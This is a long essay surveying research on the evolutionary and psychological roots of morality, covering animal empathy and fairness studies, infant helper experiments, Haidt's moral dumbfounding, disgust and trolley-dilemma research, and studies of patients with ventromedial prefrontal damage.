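The primatologist Frans de Waal starts from behaviour rather than brain chemistry. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) he argues against the idea that morality is a thin veneer over a selfish nature, and describes empathy as layered like a Russian doll. At the core, an animal catches another's emotion, as when one crying baby sets off the next. The middle layer is concern for others, which de Waal sees when a chimpanzee puts its arms round the loser of a fight. The outermost layer is taking another's perspective and giving help suited to its particular needs. His best-known example is Kuni, a bonobo in an English zoo who picked up a stunned starling, climbed a tree, spread the bird's wings and threw it into the air. De Waal calls all three layers empathy, although only the core is what Hume meant by sympathy. He thinks morality also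 grew out of reciprocity, and found that chimpanzees were more likely to share food with those who had groomed them earlier in the day.

The story about Kuni is a single anecdote, and she might have been playing. Experiments on rodents offer more control. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put rats in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube that only a rat outside could open. Most of the free rats learned to open it, but few opened an empty tube or one with a toy rat inside. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat.

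Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that the free rats might simply want company, and found them much less willing to open the door when it released the cagemate into a separate compartment. But company probably doesn't explain all of the rats' behavior. In a later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate but largely stopped freeing their cagemates. This suggests that a rat normally helps partly because the other's distress upsets it. The rat may therefore be trying to end its own discomfort, in which case its helping shows empathy but not clearly concern for the other rat.

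In 2025 two teams reported in *Science* that mice tend unconscious companions. The mice groomed an anaesthetised cagemate, licked and bit at its mouth and, in one of the studies, pulled out its tongue, which helped to open its airway. They did more for familiar mice than for strangers, and stopped when the other mouse woke. They did much less for companions that were asleep or merely still. The behaviour looks like first aid and may well have evolved because it works, but a mouse could do all of it because an unresponsive companion is disturbing, without any idea that pulling the tongue will help the companion breathe. Darwin was cautious about such cases too. He collected stories of crows feeding blind companions, but noted that herds will drive out or gore a wounded animal.

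The evidence that animals care about fairness has held up less well. In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal had capuchin monkeys trade tokens for food. A monkey that got cucumber often stopped trading, or threw the cucumber back, when its neighbour got a grape for the same token. Many took this as the beginning of a sense of justice. But *Inequity aversion in dogs* explains that human subjects who reject an unfair split usually leave the other person with nothing too, which makes the outcome more equal. A monkey that throws away its cucumber ends up even further behind its neighbour.

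The monkey might also be disappointed simply because it saw a grape and didn't get one, whether or not another monkey did. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested this using the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In some of these studies, the experimenter sometimes showed the animals a better food but gave it to nobody, or put it in an empty cage. Merely presenting better food raised the odds of a refusal by about two-thirds. Giving it to a partner had essentially no further effect, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Results for capuchins and chimpanzees alone also showed no significant effect of unfairness.

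The analysis covers only tests in which an animal accepts or refuses what it is offered, so it leaves out most of the research on dogs, which has often found that they object to unequal treatment. The authors also could not get the data from seven eligible studies, though only one of those had reported a positive result. De Waal may still be right about some species in some settings. For now, there is much better evidence that other animals respond to distress than that they object to unfairness.

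### Hunting together and choosing helpers

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared young children with chimpanzees for decades, argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that human fairness began when our ancestors could no longer feed themselves without partners. Two people who hunt together share a goal, and both know what the person driving the animal must do and what the person with the spear must do. Those standards apply to whoever takes the part, so they don't simply reflect what either partner wants. A hunter who runs off with all the meat has let down "us", and if his partner protests, he can see that the protest is deserved. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended this way of thinking to everyone who shared their culture. Rules became the way "we" do things, and people began to enforce them even when they were not the victims.

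In Darwin's account, an animal feels that it ought to have helped a companion because its concern for the companion has outlasted its hunger. Tomasello instead traces obligation to doing something together, so a hunter feels that he ought to share with his partner even if he doesn't much like him.

Tomasello's colleagues found some support for this in children. In one experiment, two three-year-olds had to pull ropes together to bring toys within reach, and one child got more than the other. The lucky child often handed over a toy to make the shares equal, but did so less when the toys had already been lying there or when the children had worked separately. Chimpanzees in a similar test showed no such pattern. In another study, three-year-olds who had learned a new game protested when a puppet played it wrong. These findings fit Tomasello's theory, but three-year-olds have already been taught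 a lot about sharing. His account of prehistory is even harder to check, because we have no fossil evidence of hunters' attitudes to one another.

Researchers have looked for signs of untaught moral evaluation in infants because they have had less instruction. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known test, which Hamlin published with Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom in 2007. Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed the puppet up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, most infants reached for the helper.

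The paper *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation, that infants associate each character with conspicuous events on the stage. For instance, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and infants may simply like bouncing. Hamlin responded with new experiments in which infants' choices depended on whether the climber gazed toward its goal. But other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) reported that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, even though Hamlin had given them detailed advice. ManyBabies 4, a much larger project led by Kelsey Lucca, tested several hundred infants aged roughly five to ten months, with laboratories around the world running the hill test to a common plan. About half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance.

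The preference may still exist in a weaker form or show up more clearly in other tests. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* used a different scene with a ball, measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and found more interest in the helper. Even the original result would have shown only that infants like helpers. An infant may prefer someone who pushes a puppet uphill without thinking that the other character did anything wrong, much as adults prefer cheerful colleagues without thinking that gloomy ones are immoral. At present the infant studies give little support to the idea that people are born with moral judgement, and the feelings Darwin described could be present from birth without it.

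### Korsgaard on judging one's own motives

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that no amount of sympathy or fair sharing is enough for morality. In her reply to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers*, she accepts that apes have rich emotions and that some animals act with a purpose in mind, and she rejects the veneer theory. But she argues that an animal's desires and emotions settle what it will pursue, however intelligent it is about getting it. A human being can step back from a desire, ask whether it is a good reason to act, and act on the answer. Korsgaard calls this ability normative self-government and thinks that morality begins with it.

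The nurse on the cancer ward feels pity for the patient and also a strong wish to avoid a scene. In the animals Korsgaard describes, the stronger feeling would decide what the animal did. The nurse can notice that she wants to avoid a scene and ask herself whether that is any reason to withhold the truth from a dying man. Stronger pity might lead her to tell him, but it would not by itself answer that question.

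Darwin partly agreed. He defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think that other animals can do this. When a Newfoundland dog pulls a child out of the water, he wrote, we do not call its conduct moral. But he thought this ability would develop in animals with social instincts if they could also remember and reflect. His explanation seems incomplete, because the swallow that remembered her nestlings would be miserable but might not ask whether she had been wrong to leave them.

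In his reply in the same book, de Waal divides morality into three levels. The first consists of feelings such as empathy and a tendency to reciprocate, and other primates share much of it. They share less of the second, the social pressure a group uses to keep its members in line. At the third level, people judge actions and intentions by reasoning and try to make their judgements consistent. De Waal concedes that he finds little comparable in other animals, but he denies that this level could exist without the other two. Evolution rarely discards anything, he argues, and people who reason about right and wrong still reason with the concerns of a social primate.

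Korsgaard could accept nearly all of that. She claims that the ability to judge one's motives is new, and de Waal claims that in humans this ability works on much older motives. Both can be true, just as writing was a new ability even though people write with hands that evolved for other things. Tomasello may help to explain how the new ability arose. A hunter who accepts his partner's protest as deserved is looking at his own conduct from outside, much as Smith's impartial spectator does, and could learn to object to it before his partner does. If so, self-government grew gradually out of social life, but its gradual origin doesn't show that it differs only in degree from what came before.

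### Would another reasoner need the same history?

The history of a species is at best indirect evidence about how each child develops. If Churchland is right, we should expect children to care about particular people before they understand general rules, and to learn those rules largely from how the people they love react. Psychologists can test this by studying children, and could find it true even if the story about warm blood is wrong. The evolutionary history adds a reason why children throughout our species are likely to develop this way, and why they start by caring about a few people close to them. Darwin noted that animals' sympathy extends only to members of their own community, and much of moral education is still about getting people to care about those outside theirs.

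None of this shows that every possible reasoner must have come to morality the same way. Darwin proposed that social instincts together with enough intellect would produce a conscience. Even if that is certain, it does not follow that a being without social instincts could not acquire one. Churchland comes closer to that claim in *Book Excerpt from Conscience*, where she writes that we would have no moral stance on anything unless we were social. That is very plausible of us, but every animal she discusses inherited its social life from earlier animals. She points out that birds came to care for their young separately from mammals, about 50 million years later. But they did so by adapting much the same ancient hormones, so they provide little evidence about whether a creature could come to care in a quite different way.

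The origin of moral feeling doesn't settle whether moral reasoning still depends on it. People may have first learned to count because they had sheep or grain to keep track of, but someone who has never owned either can still do arithmetic. A defender of feeling will say that morality is different, because concern for others is still part of understanding why their suffering matters. That may be right, but it is a claim about the present role of concern in moral reasoning, so the evidence has to come from people who are making moral judgements, including people whose feelings are unusual or damaged.

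## How much does feeling shape ordinary moral judgement?

For much of the late twentieth century, psychologists assumed that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure in the field, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and sorted them into stages by the reasons they gave. He accepted that emotions play a part in such decisions but thought that reasoning directs them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually feel that something is wrong first and then reason to defend that verdict.

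### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In an interview study from 2000, never published in a journal, Haidt and two colleagues told this story to about 30 students and challenged whatever reasons the students gave. Most people condemn the siblings at once. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or they say Julie and Mark will be hurt, although the story makes clear that they weren't. Many end up saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

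Haidt explains it with his social intuitionist model. Suppose the nurse on the cancer ward overhears a colleague telling the patient that he will be home by spring. She has an *intuition*, a quick evaluation of what her colleague did, usually with some feeling in it, and she isn't aware of any steps that led to it. The intuition produces her judgement. If the colleague asks what the problem is, she looks for arguments, and Haidt thinks she does so more like a lawyer building a case than a judge searching for the truth. Her arguments may give the colleague a different intuition, and so may just seeing that she disapproves. More rarely, people change their own minds in private, by following an argument to its conclusion or by imagining the situation from someone else's point of view.

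This is a strong version of the operational claim that competent adults use feeling when they judge. Haidt offers it only as a description of how people judge, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions often leads to bad results in public policy.

Edward Royzman and colleagues doubted that the people in such interviews had run out of reasons. In 2015 they reported that many participants didn't believe the siblings' night together would do no harm. Others thought incest is wrong whether or not it harms anyone, which is a reason even if they couldn't defend it further. Once the researchers set aside everyone who gave either answer, hardly anyone was left who condemned the siblings without a reason. The first group's disbelief also seems sensible, since nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that things would turn out well for Julie and Mark.

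Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers without having based their judgement on it. They first asked participants to explain their verdicts in their own words. They also asked about other risky activities, such as boxing, to see whether people who objected to possible harm did so consistently. Few participants met all three criteria of raising harm themselves, endorsing it when asked, and applying it to other activities. Under these stricter criteria, dumbfounding reappeared.

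McHugh's result makes it likely that some people really cannot say why they condemn Julie and Mark, but their inability to explain the verdict doesn't show that a feeling produced it. A native speaker of English can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and few people would conclude that emotion produces that judgement.

### Hypnosis, dirty desks and a bitter drink

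Psychologists have tried to test whether feelings cause changes in moral judgement by inducing a feeling and seeing whether the verdict changes. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged the same behaviour more harshly when the story contained their word. In another story, a student called Dan did nothing wrong and only chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students, but some participants still found fault with him.

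In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues used more ordinary methods. People condemned various acts more severely when the experimenters had sprayed a foul smell nearby. Sitting at a filthy desk, writing about a disgusting experience or watching a scene set in a revolting toilet also made judgements more severe, but only in people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments of this kind, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgusted participants judged more harshly than the others by 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread. This effect is very small. If we picked one disgusted and one undisgusted participant at random, the disgusted one would be the harsher judge about 53% of the time.

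Even that figure may be too high. The published experiments gave a *d* of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that experiments were more likely to be published if they found an effect. The smaller published experiments also tended to find suspiciously large effects. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard statistical method to fill in ten apparently missing studies, the published estimate fell to −0.01. Such corrections are guesses about studies nobody has seen, but the unpublished studies that Landy and Goodwin did obtain also showed almost no effect. They add that a participant seated at a filthy desk may be angry with the experimenter, and so already disapprove of someone before she reads the first story.

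Unpleasant tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgement more than pictures or memories did. One of the largest effects came from a 2011 experiment by Prinz, Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet punch or water, and those given the bitter drink judged six acts much more harshly than the others did, with an effect size (*d*) above 1.

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated this experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The participants disliked the bitter drink, rating it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But their average rating of the acts, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70.7, compared with 68.9 for those who drank water and 71.3 for those who drank sweet punch. In one analysis, the small difference between the bitter drink and water was statistically significant. Disgust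 probably doesn't explain this difference, because people who drank the punch judged the acts just as harshly. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* tested 1,412 people in two studies and found no effect of disgust, and no sign that people who are more sensitive to their bodily states respond differently.

### Is a bitter drink the right test?

The philosopher Joshua May uses results like these to argue that feeling influences moral judgement much less than Haidt and Prinz believe. Kauppinen (2019), in *What is sentimentalism?*, grants that many claims about this influence are overblown, but says that the findings are compatible with many of the key arguments of philosophical sentimentalists. The disgust in these experiments was *incidental*, meaning unrelated to the act people were judging, whereas sentimentalists are mainly interested in feelings that the act itself arouses. Similarly,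 if people who were tickled while reading bad jokes rated the jokes no higher, that wouldn't count against the theory that people judge jokes by how amusing they find them.

This seems a good defence of Hume, who thought that we disapprove of a murder because of what we feel when we consider it. Landy and Goodwin accept that feelings they didn't measure, such as anger at the act, may be the main influence on moral judgement. But a sentimentalist who thinks that such experiments test the wrong thing can't rely on the ones that succeeded, including the bitter drink experiment, which Prinz cited as evidence that emotion causes moral judgement.

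The evidence on feelings about the act itself is mixed. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead dog. Whether people would be bothered by seeing the act predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. Royzman and two colleagues later asked people about situations in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Which choice people thought would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance of their disgust and sympathy did. Perhaps feeling matters most when nothing else is at stake. All of these results are correlations, so some people may have been bothered by the act because they already thought it wrong.

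### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the psychological research on feelings about the act itself uses *sacrificial dilemmas*, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same, but people answer very differently. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Gleichgerrcht and Young, 2013) reports that, of more than 1,300 people asked online about both cases, 61.9% said they would flip the switch and only 16.1% said they would push the man.

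Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist, explains the difference with a *dual-process theory*. The thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a quick, automatic emotional reaction, and most people follow it. The thought of flipping a switch triggers a weak reaction or none, so they count the lives at stake and choose to save five. Those who would push the man do so because slower, deliberate reasoning has overridden their emotional reaction. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most brain regions have more than one function. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012) point out in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* that activity in a region therefore makes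 a given mental process more probable but doesn't establish it.

If Greene is right, people who are hurried or distracted should be less willing to sacrifice one person for five, and people who stop to think should be more willing. Researchers have tried this in 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, using time limits, memory tasks, lack of sleep and instructions to think carefully. Taken together, the results lean slightly in the direction that Greene's theory predicts, but the difference is about half the size of Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected effect for disgust, and it vanishes after a correction for publication bias. These studies count against the idea that saving the five takes slow thought. They say less about emotion, because an automatic response need not be an emotional one. (Whether Greene's findings give us a reason to distrust the alarm is a further question.)

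Gleichgerrcht and Young asked about emotion more directly, by also giving their participants a questionnaire on empathy. Those who accepted both harms scored 20.5 out of 28 for empathic concern, against 24.7 for the majority, who would flip the switch but not push. Those who accepted both were no worse at taking other people's perspectives. People who refused both harms had about the same empathic concern as the majority, so they don't seem to have refused because they were unusually concerned for others. The result held when the researchers asked 896 other people about different cases, including smothering a crying baby to save a group hiding from soldiers.

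### What does it mean to say yes?

Psychologists often call the choice to push the man "utilitarian", after the theory that we ought to do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that this label confuses *instrumental harm*, a willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, with *impartial beneficence*, a concern for everyone's good, including strangers', that can demand a lot of oneself. In 2015 Kahane and colleagues reported that people who readily accept the sacrifice in these dilemmas are not especially impartial. For example, they were less willing to give money to distant people in need and identified less with humanity as a whole. The same group later found that people with more empathic concern tend to show more impartial beneficence but accept instrumental harm less.

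Kahane's distinction matters for the role of feeling. If pushing the man shows devotion to the general good, Gleichgerrcht and Young's results suggest that people with less concern for others reason more impartially. The results don't suggest this if pushing him shows only that a person doesn't much mind harming someone.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a way to separate some of the motives that a single answer combines. In the usual dilemma, anyone who favours the better outcome must reject the rule against killing, so we can't tell from her answer whether she cares a lot about outcomes or little about the rule. She must also act to bring that outcome about, so a person who refuses may just prefer not to act.

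Their solution is to vary the dilemma. In one example, you run a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. The virus won't kill her, but the only medication that can stop it from spreading has side effects that would. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it only gives them severe stomach cramps. In two more versions, the student will die unless you let her out of quarantine to be treated at home, which could spread the virus, and again the virus is either deadly or mild. A moral norm therefore forbids acting in two of the versions and requires it in the other two. The consequences also favour acting in two versions and not acting in the other two.

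From answers to many such sets, researchers estimate three numbers between 0 and 1. *C* is the probability that the consequences settle a person's answer. If they don't, *N* is the probability that the norm settles it, and if neither does, *I* is the probability that she chooses to do nothing. In the usual kind of dilemma, where a norm forbids an act that would produce the better outcome, her probability of accepting the harm is

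C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose Ana has a *C* of 0.5, an *N* of 0.6 and an *I* of 0.5, while Ben has 0.2, 0 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.6 for both, so they would look equally utilitarian on a simple dilemma score. Now suppose the virus causes only cramps. The consequences no longer favour giving the medication, so the first *C* drops out of the formula. Ana, who cares about both outcomes and rules, would then kill the student 10% of the time, while Ben, who doesn't care much about either, would do so 40% of the time.

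When people retook the test after a month, their *C* and *N* scores were quite stable, with correlations above 0.8, but the correlation for *I* was only 0.41. None of the three scores measures feeling. One person may have a high *N* because she recoils from killing, and another because she has thought hard about rights.

### Two drugs and forty volunteers

Drugs can change people's emotional responses without exposing them to anything disgusting. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about two dozen healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, and on other days a placebo or a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. On citalopram the volunteers were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was up close, as in the footbridge case. The effect was stronger in those who scored higher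 on empathy. The researchers concluded that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others.

Sylvia Terbeck, Kahane and others gave 40 volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that slows the heart and blocks some of the bodily effects of stress. Propranolol made people less willing to push the man, the opposite of what we would expect if people refuse because the thought makes their hearts pound. As with citalopram, the change appeared only for personal harms, and those who took propranolol also seemed more decisive about them.

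So both drugs pushed judgement in the same direction, although propranolol reduces arousal. Heinzelmann and colleagues cite a study in which people whose skin responded more strongly to such dilemmas, a sign of arousal, were less likely to endorse the harm. Perhaps arousal accompanies the aversion to harming someone but doesn't cause people to refuse. But propranolol reaches the brain as well as the heart, so the experiment can't show that the body's reactions are irrelevant. Both samples were small, and because the researchers used ordinary dilemmas, we can't tell whether a drug made people care more about the victim or just made them more reluctant to act. The studies do show that changing the brain's chemistry can change judgements about harm, but this is unsurprising and would also be true if the drugs affected reasoning.

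### Unconscious reasoning or educated feeling?

Prinz claims that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, which is a stronger claim than Haidt needs. If emotion were sufficient, disgust alone should be able to make people condemn an innocent act, as it apparently did with Dan. Landy and Goodwin found 13 experiments on judgements of neutral acts, with an average *d* of 0.21, but the unpublished ones showed no reliable effect. Prinz can reply that disgust counts as moral disapproval only when it belongs to a *sentiment*, a lasting disposition to feel, say, angry when others do something and guilty when one does it oneself. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a passing feeling is not sufficient for moral judgement.

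Prinz bases his case that emotion is necessary for moral judgement partly on how people ascribe moral views to others. He told a small group of students about Frank, who insists that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when his friends smoke it. Frank then smokes some himself and feels no shame. Nearly 90% of the students said Frank really thinks smoking it is acceptable. But Frank has also broken his own rule, which would make anyone doubt his sincerity. Prinz accepts that ordinary people may be wrong about what moral judgements are, and challenges his opponents to produce a clear case of one made without emotion. The nurse who is too tired to feel anything seems to be such a case, unless Prinz denies that she is really making a judgement.

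May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that people instead reach most moral verdicts by reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. Their judgements depend systematically on whether an agent meant to do harm, whether he acted or merely let something happen, and whether he used the victim as a means. In the footbridge case the man's body stops the trolley, whereas in the side-track case the one person's death does nothing to save the five. Many people respond to this difference without being able to state it, much as they follow rules of grammar. They may feel horror because they have already registered that pushing the man would be using him.

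This explains dumbfounding at least as well as Haidt's account does. Kauppinen objects that May's notion of inference is too broad and leaves open how we reason to moral conclusions. If every process that turns information into a verdict is reasoning, then so is fear, which turns a growl and bared teeth into a sense of danger. Haidt counts a process as reasoning only if the person is conscious of at least some of its steps. May and Haidt could therefore agree about what goes on in the nurse's head and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. They would still need to find out whether the process that produces her verdict is itself affective.

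The philosopher Peter Railton thinks feeling often shapes moral judgement, and that this doesn't make the judgement any less responsive to reasons. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that affect is a learning system. People and other animals form expectations about how good or bad things will be, and adjust them when they turn out wrong. After enough experience, their feelings reflect risks and values they have never put into words. A nurse with twenty years on the ward may feel uneasy when a patient asks lightly about the spring, because other patients who asked in that tone were frightened. Her unease rests on evidence even if she can't explain it.

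Heinzelmann and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this view. Amitai Shenhav and Greene asked people how acceptable it would be to try to save a group, with a known chance of success, rather than save one person for certain. A 50% chance of saving ten people, for example, is five expected lives. The more a person's answers depended on the expected number of lives, the more that number affected activity in her ventral striatum, a region that also responds to the value of ordinary rewards. We can't be sure that this activity is a feeling, but it suggests that people weigh lives partly with the same brain processes they use to value food or money.

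Railton also has a sympathetic explanation of the reaction to Julie and Mark. He imagines siblings who play Russian roulette, survive, and feel closer for it. Most of us would still think they had done something terrible, and we would be right, because of the risk they took. People who feel that Julie and Mark did wrong may likewise be responding to how badly such a night could have gone, even if all they can say is that it's wrong.

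But people can learn from experience only through the results they see. A nurse who comforts dying patients with lies sees their relief, but never learns which of them would have liked time to say goodbye. She may gradually become at ease with lying, and that ease would be as much a product of learning as her colleague's unease. If Railton is right, someone who has lost the connection between what she sees and what she has learned to feel should also still be able to recite the rules but misjudge particular cases.

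## What happens to moral judgement when emotional parts of the brain are damaged?

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. He was an accountant with a family and a good reputation until his mid-thirties, when surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, along with some of the surrounding brain tissue. He recovered well and still scored far above average on intelligence tests, but he could no longer hold a job. He put his savings into a business with a man his family distrusted, went bankrupt, and went through two divorces. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating without choosing one.

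EVR's brain damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that links choices with emotional responses. People with damage there often seem emotionally flat and show little guilt or compassion. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave EVR moral and social problems, including Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the stolen drug. He did as well as healthy adults or better. He could list many ways of handling an awkward situation and say what each would lead to. Damasio recalls that after one session EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

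### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

Damasio explained cases like EVR's with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When something turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance with a racing heart or a tight stomach, and the vmPFC stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction. In a similar situation later, the link revives the feeling and steers the person away from the bad option. A nurse who once saw a patient break down after a doctor bluntly told him his prognosis may feel uneasy when she is about to do the same. EVR could still list his options, but on this theory none of them felt worse than the others.

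*Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain often produces the feeling without the body reacting again, through a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. So even if Damasio is right, a person may need her body to acquire these feelings but not to use them.

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test the hypothesis. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, and doesn't know when the game will end. The player wins play money with every card, but also loses some with certain cards.

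| Deck | Each card pays | Losses in every ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 down |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | $250 up |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 up |

The bad decks, A and B, look better at first. In the original order of the cards, listed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck A has no losses until the third card and deck B has none until the ninth. Healthy players in Bechara's experiments gradually moved to C and D. Electrodes on their skin also showed that they began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky deck. Patients with vmPFC damage kept returning to A and B and did not show this anticipatory response. Bechara's group reported that healthy players had the response and began to favour the good decks before they could say which decks were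 bad.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed this in 2004. Bechara had asked players open questions about what they knew and felt, which Maia and McClelland thought were too vague to reveal what the players had worked out. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their alternative, a questionnaire that asked players to rate each deck, give reasons and estimate its average result. Maia and McClelland found that players who chose well usually already knew which decks were better. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) questioned players after every ten cards while recording their skin responses. Players learned to choose well after they knew which decks were better, but not after their skin responses began to differ between good and bad decks.

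These results make it doubtful that healthy players need a gut feeling to find the good decks, but they don't explain why the patients do badly. Bechara's group reported that some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, much as EVR could describe a sensible plan and not follow it. But in 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that patients with this kind of damage played normally when the experimenters rearranged the cards so that the bad decks lost money from the start. Their main difficulty may have been giving up a deck that had looked good at first. The task also concerns only the player's own winnings, so it can't show whether people need gut feelings to see that something is morally wrong.

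### Six patients and fifty scenarios

EVR's good answers suggested that damage to the vmPFC leaves moral judgement intact. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found an exception. They tested six people with adult-onset damage to the vmPFC on both sides, caused by tumour surgery in two and a burst blood vessel in four. Their general intelligence was largely intact and their mood was normal, but their skin responses to emotionally charged pictures were impaired. Relatives' reports and interviews pointed to a severe loss of empathy, guilt and embarrassment in five of them and a milder loss in the sixth. The researchers compared them with 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

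Participants in all three groups answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. Eighteen had no moral content. Another 11 involved less emotional moral choices, such as diverting a runaway trolley. In the remaining 21, participants had to imagine doing something upsetting at close quarters, such as pushing a man off a bridge. The three groups gave similar answers about the non-moral and less emotional situations.

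Koenigs and colleagues divided the 21 upsetting situations by how the comparison groups had responded. In eight "low-conflict" cases, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost everyone in those groups said no, and the vmPFC patients always did. The other 13 were "high-conflict" cases, such as smothering a baby to save several people, on which the comparison groups were split. In each of these 13, a larger share of the vmPFC patients than of the comparison groups said yes. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, which would turn a 40% chance into about 76%. With only six patients, this difference barely reached statistical significance.

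Independent raters found the low-conflict acts about as upsetting as the high-conflict ones. Yet the patients were no more willing than others to abandon the baby, which suggests that people can reject an upsetting act without feeling horror. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, one against harming people and another for saving as many as possible. On this account, they answered like everyone else when only one rule applied. When the rules conflicted, most people's aversion to the harm inclined them to refuse, but the patients felt little aversion.

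This is evidence for a limited version of the operational claim that competent adults use feeling when they judge. People seem able to judge without feeling when a familiar rule settles the matter, but feeling may affect how they weigh competing considerations. The nurse on the cancer ward has to weigh honesty against the patient's distress, although far less is at stake than in the researchers' scenarios.

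The result is harder to interpret because each question asked "Would you…?", so a patient could have been reporting what he would do rather than what he thought was right. As with other sacrificial dilemmas, a yes alone also doesn't show the patient's motive.

### Have the patients lost emotion or something else?

The study by Giovanna Moretto's group that linked stronger skin responses to refusing harm also included vmPFC patients. Heinzelmann and colleagues report that these patients showed no such response before endorsing the harm. This fits the idea that they lack an aversion other people feel, although the propranolol experiment suggests that the bodily response itself doesn't make people refuse.

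These patients do still feel some emotion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do, and Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) proposes that the vmPFC both produces feelings about an option in the light of a moral principle and revises those feelings when the circumstances call for it. A patient who can do neither would therefore feel little horror at smothering the baby, and would also stay angry about an unfair offer even though he would gain by accepting it.

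Damage to the vmPFC affects more than emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list problems with imagining the future, thinking about what might have been, recognizing other people's emotions, and memory, including false memories that patients sincerely believe. Any of these could alter a moral judgement. For example, someone might agree to smothering a child because they can't vividly picture what it would be like.

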